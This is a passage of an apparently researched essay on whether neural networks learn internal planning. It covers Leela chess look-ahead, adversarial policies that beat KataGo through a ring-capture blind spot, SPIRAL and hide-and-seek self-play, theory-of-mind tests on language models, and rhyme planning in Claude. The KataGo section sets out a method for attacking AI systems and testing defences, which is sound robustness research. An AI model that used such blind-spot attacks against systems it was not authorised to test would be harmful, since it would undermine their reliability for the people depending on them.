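This is strong evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it also compares alternatives, which planning requires. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found some evidence that it does. In puzzles with two promising lines of play, disrupting the squares used by one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found signs that the network represents the seventh move, though the results varied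 greatly between types of position.

Leela's look-ahead does not always determine its final move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the preferred move at each layer and found 8,648 puzzles where a middle layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, but the late layers shifted the output towards safe moves, while most of the solutions required a sacrifice. Steering the network away from safety recovered 71.7% of the correct answers. Leela therefore seems to combine look-ahead with learned habits that sometimes override it.

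### Did the look-ahead come from self-play?

Leela's ability to look ahead is hard to attribute to competition with an opponent, because its training included an explicit planner. In the self-play games, tree search chose the moves, and training taught the policy network to match the search's results. If the search examined one move 600 times, another 150 times and a third 50 times, the network's targets were about 75%, 19% and 6%. A network might learn to look ahead because that is a good way to predict the moves of a program that looks ahead.

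The version that Jenner and colleagues studied had an even less direct connection with a rival, because it had no live opponent during training. It learned from a fixed dataset of an earlier model's searches, recorded in games that competition had shaped.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) produced a strong chess network without self-play. They took positions from ten million human games, had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, and trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict those estimates. To play, a program uses the network to rate every legal move and picks the best, without examining later positions. The program reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans.

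| Network, without tree search | What it learned to predict | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest | Stockfish's estimates | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy | Results of tree search in self-play | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value | Results of self-play games | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero, policy | Results of tree search in self-play | 1777 | 56.1% |

Self-play is not necessary for this level of chess. The comparison is weaker evidence about planning, because Stockfish's estimates also come from search, so both training methods gave a network a planner's results to imitate. Ruoss and colleagues measured only behaviour, and Jenner and colleagues think that the Ruoss network may also look ahead internally. The networks also differ in size, design and the information they receive, and Ruoss and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions across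 training methods.

A fairer test would train copies of one network by reward alone, without tree search. One copy would play a frozen opponent and another a learning one, and researchers would look for representations of future moves in both. The Sokoban network shows that rewards can produce planning in a network that has no opponent and no planner to imitate.

### Superhuman Go programs with a simple weakness

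Self-play should remove weaknesses, because a player that has one will eventually exploit it against itself. Mathematicians have proved that idealized versions of self-play converge to a strategy no opponent can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether this holds in practice by training an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

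The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, after training with less than 14% as much computation as KataGo had used. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring because KataGo doesn't recognize the danger in time. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. The adversary is otherwise a poor player. Even at this level, Go therefore has a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

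The adversary still won 72% of games even when KataGo's tree search examined ten million positions before each move. The search relies on the network to evaluate positions, so it can keep choosing a losing line if the network wrongly rates the ring as safe.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from known attacks to its training. The defended program beat the original adversary every time, but a newly trained one won 56% of games against a May 2024 version that searched 65,536 positions per move.
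- The researchers ran an arms race of nine rounds, training an adversary and a defender in turn. Given some search, defenders usually beat the adversaries they had already met. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the last defender's computation, won 81% of games when that defender searched 512 positions per move.
- They replaced the network's convolutional design with a vision transformer, a different architecture, and it lost to the same kind of attack.

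The arms race is the most relevant of these experiments because it supplied the conditions that the open-endedness argument requires. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, with a different size or different stones inside it, and a human who understands one can easily defend against the rest. The defenders apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general danger. In terms of the toy model, they responded to a growing N by tuning. However, nine rounds may have been too few for them to learn the general danger, and each defender faced a frozen adversary in only 18% of its games.

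Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the blind spots, since an opponent that plays the same way shares them and never exploits them. They reach this view mainly by ruling out the architecture, so it remains a conjecture. If they are right, a copy of the system is a poor substitute for the varied rivals in an animal's group.

### Self-play for language models

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to language models by having one model play both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses three cards. Training on all three games raised a four-billion-parameter model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the games contained no benchmark problems. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 expert games reached 39.7%. Two models that developers had already trained further gained only 2.0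 and 1.4 percentage points from self-play.

Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents, one of the few direct tests of whether a rival has to keep learning. Self-play improved benchmark scores more than any fixed opponent did, and training against random moves made the model collapse. The table compares self-play with training against a fixed Gemini model.

| Training step | Win rate against fixed Gemini | Self-play: win rate against its own version 16 steps earlier |
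|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model learned to exploit Gemini's fixed patterns of play, while self-play kept the challenge at the right level. The benchmark scores are better evidence of progress than the self-play column, which is weak evidence because an agent that was cycling through the same strategies, or had stopped learning, could also win about half its games.

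Part of self-play's advantage may come from the opponent's difficulty alone. At step 16, the model lost every game to Gemini. When every game is a loss, the reward is always −1, and training has no better result to reinforce. Evenly matched games provide the most information. This could explain the slow start against Gemini but not the later plateau, because a win rate of 62.5% still leaves plenty to learn from. To separate difficulty from co-adaptation, researchers could train a model against a series of increasingly strong frozen opponents, moving it to the next one whenever it started to win too often. If that worked as well as self-play, the opponent would not need to learn.

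Other recent work uses "self-play" more loosely. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, a model generates coding problems and then solves them. This resembles PAIRED's level design more than a contest, because the solver does not have to anticipate an opponent's replies.

SPIRAL's models write out their reasoning, and some of it fits the definition of planning. In one Kuhn poker example, a model holding the lowest card faces a bet, calculates that calling would lose two chips and folding would lose one, and folds. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the models' reasoning, expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of games late in training, but in only 28% of solutions to mathematics problems. Case-by-case analysis was about equally common in games (72%) and mathematics (71%). The models had been trained on a great deal of human text before self-play began, so self-play probably made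 these methods more common rather than creating them.

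## OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment

Unlike SPIRAL's language models, OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek agents started from random weights and learned everything from the game. The researchers also made the game world less varied while both teams continued to learn, which helps show whether a learning opponent is enough to keep producing new skills.

### The game

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a physics simulation. For each game, a program generates rooms and walls and scatters boxes and ramps among them. Agents can push these objects or lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase in which nobody earns reward and the seekers cannot move, which gives the hiders time to run away or move the boxes and ramps.

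After that, the hiders earn 1 point on every step when all of them are out of sight and lose 1 when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite reward. Agents also lose points for straying too far outside the arena. OpenAI points out that they get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

A single network with 1.6 million parameters controls every hider and seeker, but each agent has its own observations and its own memory, which lasts through the game. Unlike the chess network Leela, it was not trained to imitate a tree search.

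### Six strategies

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes six strategies, most of them a response to the one before. The numbers of games are approximate.

| Strategy | What the agents do | Games played before it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers pursue them | Early in training |
| Shelter building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | 25 million |
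| Ramp use | Seekers push a ramp against the shelter and jump in | 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers ride to the shelter on top of a box | 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before they shelter | Later still |

The gaps are very uneven. Hiders needed only about 10 million games to find an answer to ramps, while seekers needed another 270 million to get past it. Progress also depended on batch size, the number of samples of play used for each update of the network. OpenAI usually used 64,000. With 8,000 or 16,000, agents never reached ramp defence in the number of games allowed.

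Box surfing exploits a quirk of the simulation. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and it can do this even when it is not touching the ground. An agent that stands on a box and grabs it can therefore move the box along with itself. This lets a seeker climb a locked ramp at the edge of the arena, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The researchers did not know that surfing was possible and had expected ramp defence to be the last stage.

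Seekers could have learned box surfing without any agent working it out in advance. Over hundreds of millions of games, some seeker could accidentally grab the box it was standing on, move a short way and see a hider. Training would then reinforce whatever the seeker had just done. In that case, the base optimizer found the trick by trial and error, and the finished network only had to repeat it.

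### Less variety, fewer strategies

The researchers also trained agents in simpler worlds and counted how many of the six stages appeared. Both teams kept learning in every condition.

| Training world | Stages reached |
|---|---|
| Random walls, starting positions and boxes | 6 |
| No walls, some other features still random | 4 or 2 |
| No walls, everything else fixed | 2 |

In the simplest environment, the autocurriculum stopped after two stages. Hiders learned to build shelters, the first use of tools, but seekers never learned to use ramps, even though they had an incentive to get in. A learning opponent was therefore not enough to keep new strategies emerging.

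It is less clear that variety made the difference, because removing the walls made games more alike and also left hiders with less to build shelters from. A hider in a room may need only one box to block a doorway, while a hider in an open arena has to build an enclosure entirely out of boxes. No condition kept the walls but fixed them in one place, so the table cannot separate the effect of varied walls from the effect of having walls to build with.

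Another experiment in the same paper suggests that opportunity matters a good deal. It used a fixed room in one corner of the arena, and agents went through a similar sequence of four stages. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) later reproduced the four stages in a small version with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. Yi Wu worked on both papers, so the reproduction is not fully independent. The walls never moved, yet the seeker learned to use the ramp and the hiders learned to keep it away. Ramp use lowered the hiders' average score only from about 30 to 25, so a modest threat was enough to produce a new defence.

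Random starting positions may have helped for another reason, which Chen, Xu and colleagues illustrate with a simple game. Two players play rock-paper-scissors for up to *n* rounds, and the first player is rewarded only for winning every round. If both choose at random, this happens once in 3ⁿ games, or once in 59,049 for ten rounds. A learner that can start at the last round wins a third of the time and soon learns the value of that round. It can then practise the last two rounds, then the last three, and the total number of games it needs grows only in proportion to *n*.

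Using a ramp also takes several steps, and the reward comes only after the last one. If ramps start in random places, a few games will begin with a ramp already beside a wall, leaving the seeker with few steps to complete. Chen, Xu and colleagues produced such starts deliberately. Their program stored situations from earlier games and began 70% of new games from a stored one, favouring those where the network's estimates of the score were changing quickly or disagreed. The agents went through all four stages with half as much play as ordinary self-play required. Variety can therefore help training to discover a skill without making search any more useful to the finished network. The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues does not include this effect, because variety matters there only by adding situations that need different behaviour.

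The stage counts also depend on how long the researchers trained the agents. With more games, a world that reached four stages might have reached a fifth, and the runs with small batches might have reached ramp defence.

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, made a looser attempt to reproduce the experiment, with agents that could fly. They left out the ramps, which flying agents do not need, and reported chasing and shelter building. But they rewarded hiders directly for closing off doors and windows, and trained them on four levels of increasing difficulty, without which the hiders only learned to run away. The shelter building is therefore weak evidence that competition produces shelters. They also claimed much faster learning, but they compared their 2.3 million steps with the original experiment's 25 million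 games, each of which lasted 240 steps.

### The missing comparison

OpenAI varied the world but always trained agents against a learning opponent. Finding out what the learning opponent contributed would also require training agents in the fully varied world against an opponent that does not learn.

| | Opponent keeps learning | Opponent is frozen or scripted |
|---|---|---|
| Varied world | Six stages | Not tested |
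| Plain world | Two stages | Not tested |

Counting stages would not be a fair way to fill in the right-hand column, because five of the six strategies belong to the hiders or depend on what hiders have learned, and a frozen team of beginner hiders would rule those out from the start. It would be better to train one group of seekers against a frozen hider that already builds shelters and another group against hiders that are still learning. Researchers could then test both groups on unfamiliar shelters and look for plans inside both networks.

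The OpenAI team did train agents without opponents, but for a different purpose. These agents earned "exploration" rewards for reaching situations they had rarely visited. In the simplest version, where only the positions of the boxes counted towards novelty, the agents pushed objects around without any obvious aim. Their behaviour became less meaningful as more details counted. OpenAI concludes that competition is a more promising way to produce skills that people would recognise as useful.

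That comparison removes both the opponent and the goal. An agent rewarded for novelty has no reason to build a shelter, but a hider would have one even against a scripted seeker that never learned. The exploration experiment therefore shows that novelty is a poor substitute for hide-and-seek, but it doesn't show how much of the result depended on the seekers' learning.

### A hider that never learns

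In *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) came close to making part of the missing comparison. They placed a fixed hider in a closed corner room and trained one seeker to get in with a ramp. The table gives the seeker's average success rate over three runs of 25 million steps, for different ways of choosing where each attempt began.

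| Choice of starting situations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 15.3% |
| By a network trained to generate suitable goals | 6.4% |
| By a teacher network that sets harder and harder goals | 40.8% |
| Working backwards from success | 76.7% |
| Spreading out from solved situations (their method) | 99.7% |

A seeker can therefore learn to use a ramp against an opponent that doesn't learn. It also needed only roughly a thousandth as much training as the seekers in OpenAI's full game, where ramp use appeared after about 100 million games, or 24 billion steps. But the two tasks differ greatly, because OpenAI's seekers first had to wait for hiders to invent shelters, and they played in bigger and more varied arenas. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also helped their method by specifying in advance that situations with the ramp next to the wall are easy.

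Random starts did badly here, and their results varied widely between runs, so variety alone was not reliable either. A well-chosen order of difficulty helped most. In OpenAI's game, the hiders provided something like that order by building shelters only after the seekers had learned to chase. Here, the researchers provided the closed room and a program set the order. A single result on one skill cannot show that a program could replace a rival through all six stages, but it does show that at least one of the seekers' inventions did not require a rival.

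In *Visual Hide and Seek*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) trained hiders against a scripted seeker. The seeker chased the hider on sight, went to where it had last seen the hider, and otherwise patrolled the map. The researchers then trained a probe to predict from the hider's internal activity whether the seeker could see the hider.

| Training condition | Escaped capture | Probe accuracy | Probe accuracy, untrained network |
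|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed map, predictable patrol | 45% | 75% | 64% |
| Fixed map, random patrol | 23% | 95% | 65% |
| Random map, random patrol | 18% | 95% | 71% |
| Fixed map, predictable patrol, extra reward for staying out of sight | 19% | 95% | 66% |

An unpredictable seeker led hiders to represent much more about what the seeker could see, even though the seeker never learned. Random maps did not increase this further. A small change to the reward had the same effect as the seeker's random patrol, without adding any variety. Chen, Song and colleagues argue that moderate handicaps produce the richest representations, because a hider that can outrun the seeker has little need to know where the seeker is looking. A very slow hider learned less because it was almost always caught.

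This is evidence that a network can learn to represent another agent's point of view without facing a rival that is also learning. It provides little evidence about planning, because the probe concerned the present moment and the hider had no memory of earlier moments.

### Did the skills transfer?

OpenAI's researchers trained the hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks. They compared these agents with some that had first trained on exploration rewards and others that started from scratch.

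| Test | Task | Benefit from hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch boxes go out of sight and report how many went each way | None |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Modest |
| Sequential lock | Lock several boxes in an order that the agent has to discover | Modest |
| Construction from a blueprint | Put boxes on marked places | Modest |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder | None |

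The last result is the most surprising, because these agents had built shelters in millions of games. OpenAI thinks the agents had learned their skills in an entangled form that was hard to adapt. A hider may have learned a single routine for blocking the way in before the seekers could move, without learning to move boxes accurately as a separate skill it could use in other tasks.

We would expect a network with a general planner, one that models how boxes move and represents the goal separately, to learn a new building task quickly. The weak transfer is therefore some evidence against such a planner. The network could still have had a narrower one, like the Sokoban network, which plans routes for boxes but hasn't been shown to plan for a different goal after a little more training. The extra training might also have been a poor way to bring out abilities the network already had.

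These tests did not require rivals either. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained teams of agents from scratch on a version of lock and return with up to four agents and four boxes. When the researchers used their own method of choosing starting situations, the agents succeeded about 97% of the time. In the version with two agents and two boxes, no other method they tried had a success rate above about 5%.

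### Behaviour that looks planned

Hiders learned to lock away the ramps before building a shelter. They do this during the preparation phase, when there is no reward and the seekers can't move, and they benefit only later. A rule such as "at the start, take any loose ramp to the edge and lock it" would produce this behaviour, which looks like foresight, without any prediction of the seekers' moves. The network could have learned such a rule from the millions of earlier training games in which hiders left the ramps alone and then lost points.

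The OpenAI researchers studied what the agents did, how far they moved the objects and how well their skills transferred, but did not look for plans inside the network. Researchers could use the methods that revealed box routes in the Sokoban network to test whether a hider's network represents where the hider is about to leave a box.

In *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay*, Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues (2019) examined the internal representations of agents that played a related game, in which one agent hides an object in a house and another searches for it. These agents kept track of hidden objects slightly better than agents trained in other ways. A simple probe identified whether the object was inside or behind something else 71.5% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the best alternative network. When the object passed completely out of view, a probe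 located it 64% of the time, compared with 59.6%.

Weihs and colleagues also built planning into their hider. Before choosing a hiding place, it simulated a seeker walking through its internal map and counted the steps the seeker took to find the object. They added this component because they saw little evidence that standard recurrent networks could do such multi-step reasoning. The later Sokoban results weaken that assumption, at least for puzzles without an opponent, where a planner doesn't have to predict what someone else will do.

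### Predator or group-mate?

Hide-and-seek is hard to fit into biologists' categories of ecological and social pressure. The seeker hunts and the hider tries to escape, and Chen, Song and colleagues call the players in their game predator and prey. If predators count as an ecological pressure, as they usually do in biology, then the best-known example of an arms race between AI agents is an example of ecological pressure and does not support the social hypothesis.

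Other features look social. Hiders share a reward, so a hidden agent still loses points if a seeker can see its teammate, which gives it a reason to help. Hiders and seekers are also copies of the same network, so when the network gets better at seeking, the hiders immediately face better opponents, as in Humphrey's ratchet. But the teams never change during a game and their interests are completely opposed. No agent has to work out whom to trust, repair a friendship or compete with its own ally, which are the demands the social brain hypothesis emphasises.

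The researchers also tried versions of the game in which hiders earned extra reward for food. Hiders then had to weigh feeding against the risk of being seen, as many foraging animals do. Food made the game more ecological but no easier to interpret, because the seekers were still learning and any new behaviour could have been a response to either them or the food.

In one of OpenAI's checks, each agent had its own network, so hiders and seekers no longer shared any weights and were more like two species than members of one. All six strategies still appeared, although the agents needed more training to reach them. This suggests that whether an opponent belongs to the same "species" makes little difference to the sequence of strategies. Predictions about training are therefore better based on how the opponent adapts and what the surroundings allow both sides to do.

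## Language models trained to predict human text

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned from opponents that adapted to them. Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, where they predict text that people have already written and have no opponent. But that text comes from humans, whose large brains Humphrey and Dunbar were trying to explain, so predicting it might still put some social pressure on the model.

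### What the model's score depends on

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its score depends only on the probability it gave to the token that did come next. For a text of T tokens, the average loss is

L = −(1/T) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A model's loss on a token is 0.22 if it gave the right token a probability of 80%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over trillions of tokens.

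Some words are hard to predict without working out what a character wrongly believes. Suppose that in a novel Maya leaves her keys in a drawer and goes for a run. While she is out, Tom puts them in his coat. When Maya comes home, she says she needs to get her keys from the... The next word will almost certainly be "drawer", because Maya thinks they are still there. If she had seen Tom move them, the next word would be "coat".

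The table compares three hypothetical predictors. Each assigns 80% probability to the word it ranks higher and 10% to the other. The average assumes that Maya sees Tom in one story out of ten.

| What the predictor favours | Loss if Maya did not see | Loss if Maya saw | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the keys are | 2.30 | 0.22 | 2.09 |
| Where the speaker left them | 0.22 | 2.30 | 0.43 |
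| Where the speaker thinks they are | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

A simple rule about where the speaker left the keys achieves about nine-tenths of the possible reduction in loss. Tracking what Maya saw lowers the loss further, but only because the simple rule fails in the rarer story.

### Social selection at second hand

Novels, letters, court records and forum arguments are full of people who want things, hide things and misjudge one another, and their authors chose words with a reader in mind. If social life shaped human minds, and those minds shaped the text, then a network that predicts the text well has to capture some of what social life selected for. By this argument, social selection affects the network indirectly, through text written by people who, like their ancestors, competed with one another.

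Hubinger and colleagues make a more specific argument linking human modelling to mesa-optimizers. People often choose actions by comparing options, so predicting people probably involves reasoning about optimization. A network that can do this could use the same machinery to choose its own outputs. The argument also applies to tasks that don't directly concern people, if people generated the training data, because a model of people is a good starting point for predicting that data.

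A network can often predict what an optimizer will do without optimizing anything itself, which weakens the argument. For example, someone who knows that a commuter always catches the 8:05 can predict that they will catch it tomorrow without comparing timetables, even if the commuter chose that train by comparing them carefully. Search becomes useful to the network only when a character in the text solves a new problem well, because the network then has to find the solution too.

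The objective is another difficulty. If the network searches for a way Tom could keep Maya from finding the keys, it uses Tom's goal, and only for that scene. The next document has other characters with other goals. Such a network might contain a general search procedure, but it would take each objective from the text, much as AdA received its goals from the task.

Hubinger and colleagues expect limits on running time to favour ready-made rules, and the ability to store intermediate results to favour search. A language model has a fixed number of layers for each token, which limits search within a single step. But it can use its activity on earlier tokens and, when generating text, the words it has already produced.

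### Inferring the author

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that language models sometimes infer what an author or character believes, wants and intends, and that these inferences influence the text the models generate. He illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia in which a single unnamed author writes each article as a list of ten propositions. Some authors believe the propositions in set A, others believe those in a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions.

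Identifying the author helps predict what comes next. Suppose A and B are sets of propositions of the same size that do not overlap. A reader who knows nothing about the author would give the next proposition a 50% chance of coming from A. An author who believes everything in both sets writes four propositions from A in a row only 1 time in 16, so after such a run the odds are 16 to 1 that the author believes only A. The next proposition then has a 97% chance of coming from A, and the loss when it does is 0.03 instead of 0.69.

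Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles. A simple probe of its activity at the fifth token identified the author's type 98% of the time. If each token is one proposition, 98% is about the best possible, because authors who believe everything will sometimes write five propositions in a row from the same set. When he started the network in its average state for articles by A authors, it generated A propositions 89% of the time.

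This shows that prediction can produce a usable representation of who is writing. It isn't yet evidence of social reasoning, since the writers had no goals and no readers. A network that predicted readings from three thermometers, each with a different fault, would learn to identify the thermometer in the same way. Andreas also describes a more realistic case from 2017, a network trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. A single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was favourable, and fixing its value changed the tone of the reviews the network generated.

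A language model can write like an author who believes A or like one who believes B, depending on the context, and Andreas does not regard the model as a whole as an agent with beliefs of its own. This fits the idea of borrowed objectives. It also means that a model that has only been pretrained is a poor match for the usual picture of a mesa-optimizer with one lasting goal.

### Prediction compared with imitation

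Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that training a network to predict human text doesn't limit it to the intelligence of the people who wrote the text, because predicting a particular text is usually harder than producing a similar one. Anyone can multiply two primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model that reads the product first has to factorize it to predict the rest. Predicting a person's spelling mistake requires knowing that person well, even though making the mistake takes no skill. Authors may also spend hours on a paragraph that the model has to predict word by word, with little computation for each word.

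Yudkowsky concludes that such networks are unlikely to think as humans do, because they are solving a different and harder problem. This weakens part of the second-hand argument, since training a network to predict social minds does not necessarily push it to become one, just as a person can predict how a flint will break without behaving like flint.

Several commenters on the post accepted that a model could keep improving at the task past human level, but objected to the claim that the task is harder than being human. How hard a task is depends on how well one has to do it. Predicting internet text almost perfectly is far beyond any person, but so is predicting everything a person will see. It is also hard to infer what a particular network will learn from the best possible score. If a model has to predict the factors of a product of two enormous primes, it can spread its probability over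 all the possible digits and incur the resulting loss. Gradient descent will not teach it to factorize the number unless some small change to the weights slightly improves its predictions.

### What prediction leaves out

Humphrey thought social life was difficult because companions react to what an individual does. In pretraining, the text is already recorded, so the model's predictions do not change the next token, and no author becomes harder to predict because the model has improved. Pretraining therefore has no equivalent of Humphrey's ratchet, in which gains in intelligence make companions harder to predict and so favor further gains.

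When a language model is trained to predict human text, each prediction affects only its own score. The model therefore never gains by making a bad prediction now, as a chess player might by giving up a piece to win later. It can still benefit from preparing for later tokens. Since the model can use its earlier activity when making later predictions, gradient descent can favour working something out early if that makes later tokens easier to predict.

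Much of the training text is not mainly about minds. A model can better predict computer code, proofs, recipes and repair manuals if it knows how programs run or how materials behave, and Yudkowsky's examples include prime numbers and the results sections of scientific papers. If a novel is a source of social pressure, then by the same argument a manual on finding edible plants is an indirect source of ecological pressure. People wrote both, so the distinction between social and non-social text is a matter of degree.

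The remaining objection is that statistical shortcuts may be enough, just as the rule about where Maya left her keys was almost enough. Researchers have tested this objection more thoroughly than the others.

### False-belief tests and their altered versions

Psychologists use stories like Maya's to test children's "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others think and want. In the best-known version, Sally puts an object somewhere and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it.

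Early language models did poorly on questions about mental states. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) found that GPT-3 answered 55–60% of them correctly, compared with 90–100% of factual questions. In a later study by the psychologist Michal Kosinski, GPT-4 solved 75% of 40 false-belief tasks written for the study, about as many as six-year-old children. Tomer Ullman responded by testing GPT-3.5 on slightly altered tasks. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains, one standard task involves a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would expect chocolate.

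de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave newer models both standard and altered stories. GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 got full marks on the Sally-Anne tests, including versions about what one character thinks another believes. For the altered tests, the researchers wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, because the originals might have been in the training data. The table separates the four items that required models to picture the scene from the other ten.

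| Model | Score on ten altered items | Score on four items that require picturing the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 25% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 70% | 0% |

In one of the four difficult items, a boy named Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and someone moves it to a suitcase while he is at school. He would presumably see the flower on the suitcase when he comes back. In its reasoning, Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. The rule about where the speaker left the keys would produce the same error. De Haan and colleagues think the models struggle to picture the scene, not to reason about minds. Both explanations fit, but the percentages are rough because there are so few items. Reasoning clearly helped Claude on the other ten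 items. The researchers think it helped Claude find the right answer more reliably and did not give it a new kind of social reasoning.

Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, used a program to generate stories about characters moving between rooms, to avoid familiar plots. GPT-4 and R1 scored 100% on the original Sally-Anne story but 75% and 87% on random stories of the same length. Twelve students averaged 96% on stories from the program. A common mistake among models was to name the first place where two characters had met.

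The same researchers compared questions about belief with matched factual questions. For example, a belief question asked where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is, and the matched factual question asked where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the room with her. Every model did much worse on the belief questions, and the newer GPT-5.4 scored only nine points higher than GPT-4. Part of the gap may have little to do with reasoning about beliefs, because the model has to find the relevant event itself to answer the belief question but is told which event matters in the factual one.

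Of the tasks tested, every model did worst at predicting what characters with goals would do. This counts against the argument about reusable machinery, which depends on modelling how people pursue goals, not just on the simpler skill of keeping track of what people have seen.

Recent models have done better on other tests. In a 1,350-trial experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each container. At every level of reasoning effort, GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100% to the container where the character believed the object was. GPT-4o-mini assigned it only 12–35%. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the leading models match humans on many such tests, but simple changes of format still affect their performance. Models that correctly predict what someone thinks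 do not always act accordingly.

### What prediction alone can teach

GPT-5 and Claude went through several stages of training, so their scores cannot show what pretraining contributed. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 models with publicly available weights, including many trained only to predict text. It used 192 short passages, 16 versions each of 12 scenarios. In half of the passages, the character saw the object move. The versions also varied which location was mentioned first, which was mentioned last, and whether the final sentence said that the character "thinks" the object is somewhere or "looks for" it there.

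In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities given to the two locations varied with what the character knew. Average accuracy was 56.4%, against 50% for guessing. The best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for 613 human participants. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an increase in accuracy of about eight percentage points, but further training to follow instructions made no significant difference. One of the best models had only been pretrained, so training on prediction alone can produce some sensitivity to what other people know.

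Comparing two effects in humans and models helps to separate shortcuts from belief tracking. People are more likely to assume that a belief is false when a sentence uses "thinks", and the size of this effect in humans was near the middle of the models' range. Word patterns could explain this effect, since writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that turn out to be wrong. The effect of what the character had seen was much larger in humans than in any model. Statistics learned from text therefore seem to account for some, but not all, of human performance on these stories, at least in models of this size. The study did not include the strongest commercial models.

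In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out that researchers debating whether language models have theory of mind often mean different things by the term. Those who find it usually show that the model's answers match human answers. Sceptics ask whether the model reaches its answers by the same kind of computation as people do. Mesa-optimizers raise the same issue, because they are defined by what happens inside the network.

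*Agentic Large Language Models* describes 2024 research in which probes trained on the internals of two models with about seven billion parameters could read out a character's belief separately from the true state of the world. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) suggests that models hold an object's location in one shared place, with no special store for beliefs, and separate belief from reality by how they route information to that place. If so, the network may be reusing ordinary fact-tracking machinery to understand people, which is the reverse of the reuse that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind.

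None of these tests requires planning. To predict where Maya will look, a model has to track what she saw, but it doesn't have to compare possible futures.

### Planning a rhyme

Poetry provides better evidence that a language model plans. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model's second line was about hunger and ended with "rabbit". They asked whether the model chose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

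The model chose its rhyme before it began the second line. At the end of the first line, features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that led up to "green", even though that word did not rhyme. They tried such insertions on 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word in about 70% of them.

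This evidence is similar to that from the Sokoban experiments, because the researchers changed a plan inside the network and the behaviour changed to match. It also weakens the objection that a predictor has nothing to plan. Pretraining can reward planning because the people who wrote the text planned. For example, a poet who wants to end on "rabbit" chooses the earlier words to get there, so a network that has already guessed the ending can predict those words more easily.

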